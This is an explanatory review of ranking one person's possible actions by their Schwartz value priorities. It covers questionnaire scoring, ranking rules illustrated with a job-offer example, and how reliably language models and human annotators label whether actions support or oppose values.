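# Turning a Person's Value Priorities into a Ranking of Actions

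## What does it take to rank actions by one person's values?

Psychologists use "value" to mean a broad goal that a person treats as important in life, such as looking after family, independence, or safety. People hold many values and care about some more than others. Ranking actions by a person's values means ordering the options open to that person from the best fit with those priorities to the worst.

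Researchers have recently begun to automate the task. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues reorder the posts in a person's feed according to the values the person wants to see more or less of (*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 2026). Poole and Jahanbakhsh fit a language model's advice to the user's priorities (*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, 2026).

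Ranking actions is rarely trivial, because one option is seldom better than the rest on every value. For example, taking a job abroad can give a person independence but cause hardship for the relatives who stay behind. An action like this, which promotes at least one value and violates at least one other, is a mixed action. Ranking mixed actions requires knowing how important each value is to the person, how far each action promotes or violates it, and how to combine the two. To measure how important values are to people, psychologists have a theory and a questionnaire that researchers have tried out on tens of thousands of people.

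### Schwartz's theory of basic values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published the theory in 1992. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, repeat his definition of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". "Trans-situational" means that the goal holds across situations, so a person who values honesty values it at work and at home. Values differ in this way from norms and attitudes, which usually concern one kind of situation or object.

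Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, list seven features that most psychological accounts of values share, several of which bear directly on ranking. People use values as standards for judging actions, they order their values in a fairly lasting hierarchy, and trade-offs among the values relevant at the time affect what they do. The theory therefore supports the idea that a person's priorities can order actions, but it includes no account of how the trade-offs work or how much of one value makes up for a given loss of another.

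Schwartz derives the values from three requirements that every human group has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of the group. Because these requirements are universal, he expects people in all cultures to recognise the values. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) reports that the original study gave a 56-item questionnaire to 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries and identified ten values. The 2012 paper divided the same range into nineteen values.

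| Higher-order group | Original value | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature | Concern for equality and justice; nature; tolerance |
| Conservation | Conformity: holding back from what upsets others or breaks rules | Rules; interpersonal conformity |
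| Conservation | Tradition: keeping up customs and religion | Tradition |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability | Societal security; personal security |
| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards | Achievement |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement and novelty | Stimulation |
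| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure | Hedonism |
| Between self-enhancement and conservation | (none) | Face: protecting one's public image |
| Between conservation and self-transcendence | (none) | Humility |

The finer list can affect a ranking. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which the importance people gave to societal security strongly predicted whether they thought immigration had bad consequences, while the importance they gave to personal security did not predict it at all. A single score for "security" would have hidden this difference. But Schwartz has always described the dividing lines as arbitrary, since the values blend into one another, and he leaves researchers free to use nineteen values, ten, four or even two.

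The theory differs from earlier lists of values by explaining how the values relate. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, placing two values close together if a person can pursue both in the same action and far apart if pursuing one tends to interfere with the other. In an example from the 2012 paper, defying an authority fits both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Two broad oppositions organise the circle, with openness to change across from conservation and self-enhancement across from self-transcendence.

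The evidence for the circle is good at the level of groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch used multidimensional scaling to analyse answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. This statistical method produces a map on which values with similar patterns of answers lie near each other. On the map for all groups combined, the nineteen values fell in the predicted order. All 49 individual groups matched this map closely on one of its two dimensions, and 40 did on the other, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match.

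The circle has two limitations as a basis for calculation. First, the theory fixes only the order of the values, so the distance between two values in a diagram does not measure how strongly they conflict. Schwartz and colleagues warn that values drawn exactly opposite each other need not conflict most strongly. Second, the maps are based on differences between people, which leaves open whether the same oppositions hold within one person.

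### From questionnaire answers to a value profile

Researchers usually measure the nineteen values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It has 57 items, three for each value, and each item describes in one sentence what matters to a person. For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" represents hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" represents conformity (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*). Respondents rate how much the person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

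The word "value" does not appear in the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that many people have never put their values into words but can still recognise them in somebody else. The answer scale deliberately has two options for "unlike me" and four for degrees of likeness, because most people consider most values desirable and the finer distinctions are at the upper end.

Scoring takes two steps. The raw score of a value is the average of its three ratings. The centred score is the raw score minus the person's own average over all the values:

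centred score of value *v* = raw score of *v* − the person's average raw score

Suppose a respondent rates the three items for benevolence-caring 6, 5 and 6, and averages 4.2 over the whole questionnaire. The raw score is 5.67 and the centred score is 1.47. A more reserved respondent might rate the same items 5, 4 and 5 and average 3.2 overall. The raw score is then one point lower, at 4.67, but the centred score is still 1.47. Centring removes the effect of a person's habit of answering high or low and leaves the importance of a value relative to the person's other values. A negative centred score therefore means that the value matters less to the person than the average value does, not that the person rejects it.

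Schwartz usually prefers such relative priorities to absolute ratings because, he argues, behaviour depends on the balance between the values that favour it and those that oppose it. Choosing centred scores over raw ones can change which action ranks first.

To show the usual pattern, Schwartz and Cieciuch averaged the centred scores within each of the 49 groups and reported the median group. Benevolence-caring scored highest, at 0.79. Self-direction of action scored 0.60, personal security 0.28 and achievement 0.08, and dominance scored lowest, at −1.40. Individuals can differ greatly from these group figures.

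The questionnaire is a fairly coarse tool for a single person. Each value's raw score is the sum of three ratings from 1 to 6, so only sixteen scores are possible. Since there are nineteen values, no one's raw scores can rank them all without ties. Some of the scores are also unreliable. Schwartz and Cieciuch measured how well the three items for each value agree with one another, using Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that approaches 1 when the items move closely together. It averaged 0.70 over the nineteen values but was only 0.58 for personal security and 0.47 for humility. The four higher-order groups, which pool many more items, averaged 0.84. A ranking that depends on which of two refined values a person scores slightly higher may therefore reflect noise, and the ten broader values or the four groups are safer where finer distinctions are not needed.

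### The problem in formal terms

The measurement produces a value profile, which is the importance one person gives to each value on a fixed list. For *n* values, the profile is a row of numbers *w* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ). Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for example, represent each user by nineteen centred scores. A profile can also be just an order of the values from most to least important, or a set of positive weights that add up to 1. The questionnaire does not produce such weights directly, so anyone who wants them has to decide how to convert the scores.

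The other input is the score table *s*, which contains an action score *s*(*a*, *v*) for each available action *a* and value *v*. The score is positive if the action promotes the value and negative if it violates it, and its size measures how far. A ranking rule takes *w* and *s* and returns an order of the actions, possibly with ties.

An action's score on a value needs a sign to show whether the action promotes or violates that value. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, a language model rates how relevant each value is to a user's question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's centred score for that value and steers the answer towards the two values with the highest products. Relevance is enough for choosing which values an answer should respect, but not for ranking the possible answers, because benevolence is just as relevant to abandoning a sick friend as it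 is to visiting one.

There are three basic rules:

- A weighted sum multiplies each of an action's scores by the weight of the value concerned, adds up the products and puts the action with the highest total first.
- Strict priority, also known as a lexical rule, compares the actions on the most important value alone and consults the next value only if actions tie on it.
- A threshold rule sets a floor, which is a minimum score on a value, and excludes every action that falls below it, whatever its other merits.

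The rules use different parts of the profile. Strict priority uses only the order of the values, so a person who cares slightly more about benevolence than about achievement gets the same ranking as a person who cares ten times as much. A weighted sum also depends on the sizes of the weights, so it requires much better measurement. A floor can work without weights, but it only divides actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Ranking the acceptable actions requires a second rule, which is why floors mostly appear in hybrid rules.

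The social media system is a complete working example, in which the "actions" are posts, a language model labels the values each post expresses, and users set weights for the values they want to amplify or dampen. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed people their own feed in two orders, one ranked by their chosen values and one by the platform's usual predictions of engagement, and asked which was which. People could tell the difference, although it became harder as they combined more values. Because the comparison feed ignored users' stated values, the result is evidence that a ranking can reflect a person's priorities in a way they recognise, but it doesn't show which ranking rule reflects them best.

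### A running example

A person gets a job offer in another city while one of their parents is recovering from an operation. The person can take the job now (A), decline and stay (B), ask for a later start (C), or decline but ask the employer to consider them again next year (D). Four values are at stake. The numbers below are made up.

| Action | Benevolence (weight 0.4) | Self-direction (weight 0.3) | Achievement (weight 0.2) | Security (weight 0.1) |
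|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job now | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| B: decline and stay | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| C: ask for a later start | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D: decline, ask again next year | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

The four values come from the four higher-order groups, so they form two opposing pairs on the circle: benevolence against achievement, and self-direction against security. A, B and D are mixed actions. C promotes all four values, but each only a little. Promoting opposing values on the circle together is unusual but possible.

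No action in the table beats another on every value. From best to worst, the order is B, D, C, A on both benevolence and security, and the reverse on both self-direction and achievement. Each pair of values has half the total weight. The person clearly puts benevolence first and security last, but these priorities do not determine what to do until someone picks a rule for ranking the actions.

Four reasonable rules put four different actions first:

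| Rule | First choice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A | High scores on self-direction and achievement outweigh the harm to benevolence |
| Strict priority | B | B has the highest score on benevolence |
| Floor of −0.5 on every value, then weighted sum | C | A falls below the floor on benevolence and B on self-direction; C then comes out ahead of D |
| Strict priority with a tolerance of 0.1 | D | B and D count as tied on benevolence, and D is better on self-direction |

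The tolerance in the last row is the largest difference in action scores that still counts as a tie. B scores 0.8 on benevolence and D scores 0.7, a difference that a person might well consider too small to decide between two ways of caring for a parent.

All four rows use the same profile and score table, so better measurement of the person or the actions would not remove the disagreement. The last two rules also each depend on a number that is in neither *w* nor *s*. The 57 answers don't establish how badly an action may violate a value before it is ruled out, or what difference in benevolence is too small to count. Whoever builds the ranking has to ask the person or decide for them.

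## How does a machine label an action as supporting or opposing a value?

The action scores in the running example were made up. A system that ranks real actions has to derive its scores from text, and recent systems mostly use a language model for this. The system takes a description of an action and returns one row of the score table.

The builder first decides what text the model reads and which values to ask about. For each value, the model must then judge whether the value is relevant to the action, whether the action promotes or violates it, and how strongly. Many published systems leave out one of these judgements, which may not matter for their original task but can distort a ranking of actions.

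### The text and the list of values

The description of an action has to include the situation. A model given only the words "take the job now" has no basis for a low benevolence score, even if the person has a parent recovering from an operation. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show that a few added words can change the labels their model, Kaleido, produces. For "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido rates consent as relevant but able to count either for or against the kiss. If the sentence adds that Marco doesn't agree, consent counts against it. If it adds instead that Marco is sick, health also becomes relevant and counts against the kiss.

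The list of values can be open or fixed. To train Kaleido, Sorensen and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4 name any relevant values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had written. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, contains about 4,200 different values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties. An open list can include a value as specific as "friend's well-being", but nobody's value profile includes a weight for it.

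Ranking actions with such labels therefore requires translating them into the values of the profile. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes one such translation. A language model rated how important each of the ten Schwartz values was to a ValuePrism entry on a scale from 1 to 5, and the entry was labeled with the values that scored 4 or more. Ten psychologists then checked 3,000 of the results. These ratings measure only importance, but each ValuePrism entry already records whether the consideration supports or opposes the action.

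A fixed list of values matches the profile from the start, but it needs definitions that settle borderline cases. The definitions in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), revised after comparisons between human annotators and a labelling model, include instructions on when not to apply a label. Stimulation means excitement or challenge for its own sake, so trying something new does not count unless the excitement is the goal. Taking a job in another city would therefore not promote stimulation merely because the city is unfamiliar. Hedonism excludes comfort and stress relief unless enjoyment is the main aim.

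*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard definitions of the Schwartz values run to about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that models handle long instructions less well. Its system therefore runs a small model five times on each text. It accepts the values that appear in nearly every run, drops those that appear rarely or never, and sends only the uncertain ones to a larger model. On one dataset, that left an average of 3.3 values out of 20 to define. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead put all nineteen values into one prompt, because the values in Schwartz's theory are related and a model can judge them better side by side.

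### Relevance and direction

The simplest schemes record only whether a value is involved. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators read short Russian texts and picked the most prominent of the ten Schwartz values in each. With only one choice, an annotator cannot record that taking the job affects both achievement and benevolence. Zhu and colleagues allow several values per text, each labeled 0 or 1. But the small model is instructed to identify the values most prominently "reflected or opposed" in the text, so a value gets a 1 whether the text supports or opposes it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's relevance scores also don't distinguish support from opposition.

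*VALUENET* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) is an early dataset that does record direction. The researchers searched an existing collection of social situations for keywords connected with each of the ten values and selected 21,374 scenarios, most of them a single short sentence. Four crowdworkers judged how each scenario would affect the value in question, answering "yes" (a positive effect), "no" (a negative effect) or "unrelated", which the researchers coded as +1, −1 and 0. The dataset keeps only the scenarios on which at least three workers agreed.

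Qiu and colleagues then trained several language models to predict the labels. A model takes the name of a value followed by a scenario and returns a number between −1 and 1. Running it ten times, once for each value, gives a complete row of action scores. However, each sample pairs a scenario with a single value, so the workers never filled in a complete row. Their labels are therefore not a direct test of how the model scores a mixed action on all ten values.

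The early models were mediocre. BERT, a standard language model of the time, labelled 61% of the scenarios correctly and recognised opposing scenarios more reliably than supporting ones. Another model, BART, has the highest reported accuracy, 67%, but that figure is doubtful because the same table shows that BART found none of the opposing scenarios (a recall of zero). The other models' figures imply that about half of the test scenarios were opposing, so a model that missed them all could not have reached 67%. Newer models do better. Zhu and colleagues report 78% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on a modified version of the dataset.

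Given a situation and a value, Kaleido separately predicts the value's relevance and its valence, which is whether the value supports the action, opposes it or could do either depending on the context. The model therefore doesn't have to represent irrelevance as weak opposition. When someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty is relevant and opposes the lie, the friend's well-being is relevant and supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant.

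The full Kaleido system generates 100 candidate considerations, removes the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and scores the rest. For "gambling with my boss", it lists personal enjoyment in support and professionalism, loyalty and financial well-being in opposition. A system that looks for considerations on both sides might produce a contrived defence of something terrible. To check for this, Sorensen and colleagues tested it on ten clearly bad and ten clearly good situations that they wrote. The system produced no support for the bad ones and no opposition to the good ones. This was a small test of extreme cases, so it provides little evidence about ordinary decisions such as the job offer.

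Sorensen and colleagues also combine the outputs into a verdict on an action *a*:

V(*a*) = sum over all considerations *v* of R(*v*|*a*) × V(*v*|*a*)

R is the relevance of the consideration to the action, and V(*v*|*a*) is its valence. Users can remove a consideration by setting its weight to zero, but otherwise each one is weighted by its relevance to the situation, regardless of who is deciding. Ranking actions for one person would require multiplying each term by that person's weight for the value. The formula is still useful for finding hard cases without personal weights. When the considerations conflicted, other researchers were more likely to have classed the situation as morally ambiguous or controversial.

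A research competition, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), divided the task in a similar way. Systems first had to detect which of the nineteen refined values a sentence referred to, and then whether the sentence "attains" or "constrains" each one, wholly or partly. About half of the 74,231 sentences in the English data express at least one value. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) explains that annotators marked the shortest stretch of text that expressed a value, then either labelled its direction or left it uncoded. The experiments in that paper use only the first task, so their models detect whether a value is present but not whether the sentence supports or opposes it.

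### Strength

ValueNet's models and Kaleido both return decimals, but these do not reliably measure how strongly an action supports or opposes a value. Suppose that Kaleido reads a description of taking the job now and gives benevolence a relevance of 0.9, with probabilities of 0.1 for "supports", 0.8 for "opposes" and 0.1 for "either". Subtracting the probability of "opposes" from that of "supports" and multiplying by relevance gives an action score of −0.63. This is close to the −0.6 in the running example but has a different meaning, because Kaleido's numbers are the probabilities of its possible answers. A very small harm could score near −1 if it is certain to be a harm. ValueNet has the same problem, because its human labels contain no degrees. An output of 0.5 may mean a mild benefit or an even chance that the right label is +1 rather than 0.

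Measuring how strongly an action supports or opposes a value requires labels with degrees. For the social media system, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had GPT-4o score each post from 0 to 6 on each of the nineteen values. Scores from 1 to 6 range from slight to strong support. Posts that do not express the value and posts that contradict it both score 0. A post mocking religious customs and a post about the weather would both get 0 for tradition, so a user who gives tradition a high weight cannot use it to rank the first post below the second.

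Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a scale from 1 to 6 to check how strongly their system's finished answers express each value. They tell the labelling model to rate only the concrete recommendations, actions, trade-offs and reasoning in an answer, because an answer could otherwise get a high rating just by naming a value. However, the lowest rating, "not like this concept at all", covers both values that an answer ignores and values that it opposes.

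Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, solve this problem with a separate code for missing evidence. Their system reads a person's chat histories and estimates which values the person shows in each relationship. A language model rates each conversation from 1 to 5 on ten values, where 5 means that the person strongly demonstrates the value and 1 means that they demonstrate its inverse. If a conversation contains no evidence either way, the model returns −1, for "no data". The researchers added this code because models in pilot tests without it gave artificially low ratings to values that had not come up. The model also scores the amount of evidence for each rating from 0 to 100, which separates strength from confidence, unlike Kaleido's probabilities.

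Other researchers use signed scales. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas such as whether a government should monitor all data to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. A second model then gave each response two scores per value. Similarity, from 1 to 6, measures how closely the response behaves in line with the value. Valence, from −2 to +2, measures whether the response criticises or defends the value. The researchers use both scores to distinguish models that merely simulate a value from those that consistently endorse it. Valence is more useful for a score table because it has a sign.

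Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, combine direction and strength in five labels: strongly opposes, somewhat opposes, neutral, somewhat aligns and strongly aligns. Their labelling model takes the situation, the question and the response together as input and labels one value at a time. They needed the labels only to separate responses that express a value from those that do not, but the scale would suit a ranking of actions well.

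| Scheme | Labels for each value | Separates opposed from absent? | Measures strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | One main value per text | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0 or 1 | No | No |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for questions | Relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1 | No | Only of relevance |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for answers | 1 to 6 | No | Yes, for support |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | 0 to 6 | No | Yes, for support |
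| Qiu and colleagues | −1, 0 or +1 | Yes | No |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Relevance; supports, opposes or either | Yes | No |
| Touché | Attained or constrained, if present | Yes | No |
| Koo and colleagues | 1 to 5, or "no data" | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Similarity of 1 to 6; valence of −2 to +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Five labels from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns" | Yes | Yes |

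Some of these labels convert easily into action scores between −1 and 1. The five labels of Han and colleagues could become −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the valence scores of Zhang and colleagues could be halved. A rating *r* from Value Faces could become (*r* − 3)/2, if 3 counts as neutral and "no data" stays separate. These conversions assume equal steps on each scale. If a scale doesn't measure opposition, no conversion can recover the negative scores.

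### Why "absent" and "opposed" must stay apart

Suppose a model labels the running example on a scale like the 0-to-6 one, and gets every positive score right but returns 0 wherever an action violates a value. The weighted sums change as follows.

| Action | Total with correct scores | Total with negative scores set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A: take the job now | 0.24 (first) | 0.50 (first) |
| B: decline and stay | 0.10 (last) | 0.38 (second) |
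| C: ask for a later start | 0.22 (second) | 0.22 (last) |
| D: decline, ask again next year | 0.20 (third) | 0.32 (third) |

The cautious option, C, falls from second place to last. Its total stays the same because it violates no value, while the other totals rise by the weighted harm that the labels now miss, which is 0.28 for B, 0.26 for A and 0.12 for D. The more an action harms the person's values, the more the error raises its total. The error would also be easy to overlook, because A comes first either way.

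Removing the negative scores can also cause errors under the other rules. With a floor of −0.5 on every value, A and B should both drop out, leaving C in first place. Without negative scores, no action can fall below the floor, and A wins. Under strict priority with a tolerance of 0.1, D should come first because it violates self-direction less than B does. Without negative scores, B and D tie on benevolence, self-direction and achievement, so B wins on security, the least important value. Plain strict priority gives the same ranking as before, but only because no two actions have negative scores on benevolence. If two did, they would wrongly tie on it.

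In their pilot, Koo and colleagues found the opposite mistake, treating an absent value as an opposed one. It would have affected some values far more than others, because in their main study the model rated self-direction in over 94% of conversations but tradition in only 18%. If a person scored 4 on tradition whenever it came up, and the other 82% of conversations each counted as a 1, their unweighted average would be 1.54. Someone who respects tradition would then appear to reject it.

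In a ranking of actions, the same mistake makes the result depend on wording. If none of the descriptions mentions tradition, a weighted sum subtracts the same penalty from every action and the order stays the same. But if one description happens to mention a family custom that the action respects, that action avoids the penalty and may rank above better ones. The code for "no data" can also distort the ranking if a programmer forgets to remove it. If the code is −1 and the scale runs from 1 to 5, missing data counts as worse than outright opposition.

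Even on a signed scale, a score of 0 can cover several cases. The action may not affect the value, or it may help and harm it equally, as when someone moves away from a sick parent but sends money home. Both would probably be "neutral" on the scale of Han and colleagues. A 0 can also cover disagreement, because in one version of ValueNet, Qiu and colleagues added scenarios on which the workers had disagreed to the "unrelated" class. A scenario that two workers considered good for a value and two considered bad for it could then get the same label as one unrelated to that value.

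Koo and colleagues leave "no data" ratings out of their averages, which is sensible when estimating what a person is like from many conversations. For a single action, how a missing rating is handled can change the ranking. Suppose nobody can tell how asking for a later start (C) would affect achievement. Counting the missing score as 0 gives C a total of 0.18, which puts it behind D at 0.20. Averaging over the three values with scores gives C 0.18 ÷ 0.8 = 0.225, which puts it ahead. The first method assumes that the action has no effect on achievement, and the second assumes that its effect resembles its average effect on the other values. If the order depends on this choice, the system should ask the user for the missing information.

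### What a text expresses and what an action does

A sentence can express a value even if the action it describes harms that value. Someone might write, "I'm taking the job because family comes first, and the salary will help my parents." A model that labels the values expressed in text could reasonably give this a high score for benevolence. The −0.6 in the running example instead represents the effect on a parent who has to recover without help.

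Most of the recent schemes label the values that something expresses. This suits the social media system, because its users are choosing which posts to read and will see what those posts express. It also suits Value Faces, which describes how people come across to others. But a person choosing between actions usually needs to know how each action would affect the things they care about.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tell their labelling model not to count the phrase "this supports benevolence" as evidence for caring unless the answer recommends helping specific people. Han and colleagues likewise ask for a judgement of intent, actions and attitudes, and warn against relying on phrases such as "I value". Both instructions stop a model from counting empty words as support for a value, but neither requires it to judge whether the recommended action would work.

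ValueNet's labels are closer to what a ranking needs because workers judged how each scenario would affect a value. But the scenarios are only about twelve words long, so the workers could judge only the typical effect of such an action, which may be far from its effect in a particular person's circumstances. Kaleido instead labels whether a value or duty is a reason for or against an action. A duty to be honest opposes a lie even if the lie turns out well for everyone. The labels in the Touché data can also differ from actual outcomes. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, a call to protect the natural environment counts as attaining the value of concern for nature, although the call has not yet protected anything.

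Consequences are also uncertain, and a single action score hides this. In the running example, asking for a later start scores 0.3 on self-direction. That could be a small but certain benefit, or the average of two equally likely outcomes in which the employer either agrees (0.8) or withdraws the offer (−0.2). A model given only "ask for a later start" has to guess both the outcomes and their probabilities. Having it score each outcome separately would at least let the user, who probably knows more about the employer, correct the probabilities.

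## How far can the labels be trusted?

Checking a model's labels requires correct answers to compare them with. People often disagree about which values a text expresses, which limits what any accuracy figure can mean.

### How far people agree with one another

Epstein and colleagues measured this disagreement on 5,211 posts from the social network X. They recruited Americans, trained them on the nineteen values and turned away those who failed a short test. The remaining 1,079 participants each rated 30 posts, scoring every value from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). This produced 32,370 annotations, with a median of six people rating each post.

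The researchers compared two people's ratings of a post using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly they order the nineteen values from most to least expressed. A result of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation averaged only 0.201 between two people, and 0.260 between one person and the average of the post's other raters.

The measure understates agreement on posts that express few values. Suppose one reader finds only a trace of caring in a post, and another finds only a trace of tolerance. They agree on seventeen of the nineteen values, but their correlation is slightly below zero. If both readers give every value a 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the pair is left out of the average. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing these correlations with one another rather than reading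 them as absolute measures of quality.

However, some of the disagreement is between participants who both understood the post. In one post, an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One participant saw gratitude towards someone who had helped him, which suggests caring and dependability. Another wrote that the post was "about his success", which suggests achievement.

Easier tasks produce more agreement. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, two annotators chose the same main value for 62.4% of 1,000 Russian texts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58. The researchers had kept only texts that two language models labelled identically, so the collection favours clear cases.

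Agreement between labelers may also depend on how the question is asked. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026), three experts first judged posts for one value at a time. Their average kappa was 0.30, and for conformity it was 0.09, barely better than chance. Three other experts, who could assign several of the ten values to each post, reached 0.60 overall. The posts and experts also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result gives some support to Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' use of a single prompt for all nineteen values.

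Experts usually agree with one another only slightly more than non-experts do, by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, according to *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the expert-labelled news articles and party manifestos used in the Touché competition. For these texts, 21 senior experts reviewed the annotations and settled disagreements. This gives every sentence a single label, but it doesn't show that other readers would accept it.

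### How well models match people

Epstein and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o against the same human ratings. The first had no training on the task. They fine-tuned the second on the average ratings of the 600 posts that raters agreed on most. The third adjusted the fine-tuned model's ratings to the individual reader.

| Comparison with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
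|---|---|
| GPT-4o without training on the task | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

The untrained model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the average rating of eight or more people, probably because training on averages removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

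The personalised model also uses each person's answers to 25 calibration questions. In each question, the person sees a post and judges how strongly it reflects one value. For example, one question is how strongly "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects pleasure, and another is how strongly it reflects novelty.

To find questions that divide people, the researchers had 51 participants rate the same 30 posts on all nineteen values, giving 570 combinations of post and value. They subtracted each combination's average rating from the individual ratings, leaving only the disagreements. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns of variation in data, then reduced the disagreements to 25 patterns that accounted for 86% of the variation. For each pattern, the researchers chose the combination that represented it most strongly, which gave them 25 questions.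 They then trained a separate statistical model for each value to predict a person's rating from that person's 25 answers and the fine-tuned model's labels.

The improvement from 0.294 to 0.334 is modest, and it may be smaller for new users. The researchers tested the system on new posts, but they had trained it on other ratings by the same people. The questions also cover only some of the values. They omit humility, on which the personalised and fine-tuned predictions differed most, by an average of 0.77 points on the 0-to-6 scale.

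### Why another test favoured the model

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the labels for their social media system on posts from the same annotation project and got a more favourable result. They used GPT-4o without fine-tuning, but with definitions and two worked examples in the prompt. The model did better than a typical annotator on mean absolute error, the average distance between two ratings on the 0-to-6 scale. Its ratings were 0.95 points from the average human rating, while an individual's ratings were 1.07 points from the average of the other raters.

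The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Epstein and colleagues tested how well a model reproduces one person's order of the values in a post, while Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested how close a model's numbers come to a group's average. An average reflects fewer personal quirks than one person's ratings, and a labeller can come close to it without getting the order of the values right.

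Suppose the average ratings for three values are 1, 0.5 and 0. A labeller that returns 0 for all three is off by only 0.5 on average, even though it doesn't rank them, while a person who answers 3, 2 and 0 ranks them correctly but is off by 1.17.

This is a serious problem because most of the human ratings were low. The averages that Epstein and colleagues report for each value imply an overall mean of about 0.77. A labeller that always answered 0 would have an error of roughly 0.77, which is lower than GPT-4o's, but would be useless for ranking. GPT-4o also had a lower root mean square error than individual annotators, at 1.45 against 1.74. That measure penalises large misses more heavily, so always guessing low helps less, but it still compares the model with an average.

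Performance also varied by value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' detailed results show GPT-4o doing worse than individuals on stimulation, achievement and personal security.

A ranking compares different actions on the same value, which neither test measures directly. The rank correlation compares different values within one post. If a model rated tradition one point too high for every action, both tests would count this as an error, but a weighted sum would still put the actions in the same order. The tests also don't cover opposition to a value, because the ratings have no negative numbers.

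### Which values models confuse

Confusing benevolence with power is a worse labelling mistake than confusing it with universalism, because benevolence and universalism both involve helping someone, while confusing benevolence with power reverses the motive.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* tested this with twenty language models, each of which gave its three best guesses for the main value of each text. The reference answers were the labels that the two earlier models had agreed on. For 95% of the texts, at least one of the two human annotators had independently chosen the same value. The twenty models' first guesses matched the reference 68.3% of the time, and one of their three guesses matched it 89.2% of the time.

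The models confused neighbours on the Schwartz circle much more often than opposites. The wrong label was a neighbour of the reference value in 50.9% of errors, compared with 24.4% expected if the wrong labels were shuffled at random. It was an opposite value in 6.4% of errors, compared with an expected 10.8%. When a model wrongly chose a neighbour, the reference value was among its other two guesses 87.5% of the time.

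Many of the errors ran mainly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. In effect, they often labelled a demand for fair treatment of everyone as kindness towards particular people. They also tended to label tradition texts as conformity, and conformity texts as security.

The models also often mislabelled security as power because they treated protective control as dominance. A protective action could therefore fall in the ranking for a person who cares about security and dislikes power, because the protection they like would be counted as power. The two values are neighbours on the circle but belong to different higher-order groups. Using the four groups instead of the ten values raised accuracy only to 82.0%, since 55.5% of the errors were between groups.

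These problems were much worse with some models than with others. Gemma-4-26B gave the right first answer for 85.9% of the texts, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. All the models received only the names of the values, so definitions might have prevented some errors. Milkova and Rudnev (2026) found in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* that different models interpret values differently, and that revising the prompt after studying the errors it produces brings the labels closer to those of experts.

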